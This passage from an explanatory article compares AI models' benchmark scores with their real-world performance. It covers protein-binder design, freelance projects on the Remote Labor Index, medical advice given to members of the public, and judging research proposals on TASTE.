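In further tests, GPT-6.2 wrote new amino-acid sequences for proteins that already had a suitable shape. The table combines figures from 羅's report and 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

| Task | Tested | Bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for proteins that bind MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| New sequences for proteins that bind VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
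| New sequences for proteins that bind PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The success rate depends heavily on how much the model is given to start with. Redesigning a protein that already binds is usually easier than inventing one, although most attempts with PD-1 still failed. Results also varied by target in the main experiment. IL-17A accounted for 18 of the 35 successes, and TrkA for only one.

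The 11% success rate is for the whole design process, not GPT-6.2 alone. GPT-6.2 supplied the shapes, but people chose the targets and binding sites, and specialised models wrote the sequences and discarded weak candidates before the test. Without that screening, the rate would probably have been lower. 凤凰网 compares the 11% with the 19% reported in the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The two studies used different sets of targets, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the general model is better.

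An 11% success rate would be a dismal exam score, but it can be useful in a laboratory because testing identifies the 35 successes and researchers can discard the other 287. Binding is only a first step towards a drug. 羅 notes that nobody has yet established whether the proteins avoid other targets, remain stable, have the intended biological effect or are safe.

### Freelance projects

Most work can't be checked with a kernel or binding test, so a client has to judge the finished product. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how well AI agents do such work, using real freelance projects in fields such as video, architecture, game development and product design. The projects took professionals an average of about 29 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

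In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). That is a large improvement in thirteen months, but the best model still fell short of the professional on most projects.

GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% and 21% are not directly comparable, because a GPQA question requires one correct choice, while a project can fail because of one bad component in an otherwise good design. If a project had 20 parts and a model got each part right 93% of the time, independently, it would complete only 23% of projects without a fault (0.93²⁰). A model can therefore be highly accurate on small questions and still complete few projects.

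Models seem to fall short mainly in carrying out long tasks, and less in knowledge or communication. In the original Remote Labor Index study, evaluators most often rejected work for poor quality or missing parts, and some files were corrupt or empty. Many of the projects are also visual, and models are known to be weak at visual work. Epoch AI laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models to find the step in the instructions where each part first appears. The top models scored around 40% in spring 2026, on a task that seems to take a person well under half an hour. The Remote Labor Index scores do not show how often each kind of fault causes the newest models to fail. Epoch AI argues that reasoning tests are still useful because they can help explain why a model fails at a whole job.

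### Medical advice for the public

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of gap. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

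| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than people without one. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the model users were simply less knowledgeable.

Poor communication kept people from naming the condition. The models could nearly always name it when they had the whole description, but people left out important details, and the models did not always ask for them. When a model did suggest a relevant condition, often among several others, people did not always pick it out. Accuracy was also a problem in choosing the action, since the models alone were right only slightly more than half the time.

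All three models wrote clear English, but clear writing does not make up for failing to ask a necessary question. Part of a doctor's skill is getting the relevant facts from a patient who doesn't know which facts are relevant. A medical exam doesn't test this skill because it prints those facts in the question. Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam-style questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but an exam score would not measure that.

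### Judging research proposals

A researcher also has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

With 92 pairs, a model that picked at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model's score was at the edge of that range, and choosing the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The earlier result may have been partly luck, and a score somewhat below 50% can also occur by chance, so the rerun doesn't show that models are getting worse at judging research. Luck is a less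 likely explanation for the 17-point gap between the best model and the human estimate.

The model only has to name one of two proposals, so poor communication can't explain the shortfall. If the expert labels are right, the shortfall is in accuracy. But the labels are judgments about which research is more promising, and people agree with them 77% of the time. A model can therefore lose a point on TASTE by disagreeing with an expert about a close call, which is a different sort of mistake from getting an energy level wrong. The models may also have been influenced by how well the proposals were written. Persuasive wording misled AI graders of research ideas in other experiments, but the TASTE scores don't show whether it did here.

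Better evidence about expert work could come from settings where experts already judge each other. Epoch AI suggests asking whether an AI system can win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference or publish an article in a law review. These tests would assess the choice of problem and the explanation as well as the answer. But human readers would again be judging the whole text, so the organisers would have to find out how much of any success was due to the writing.
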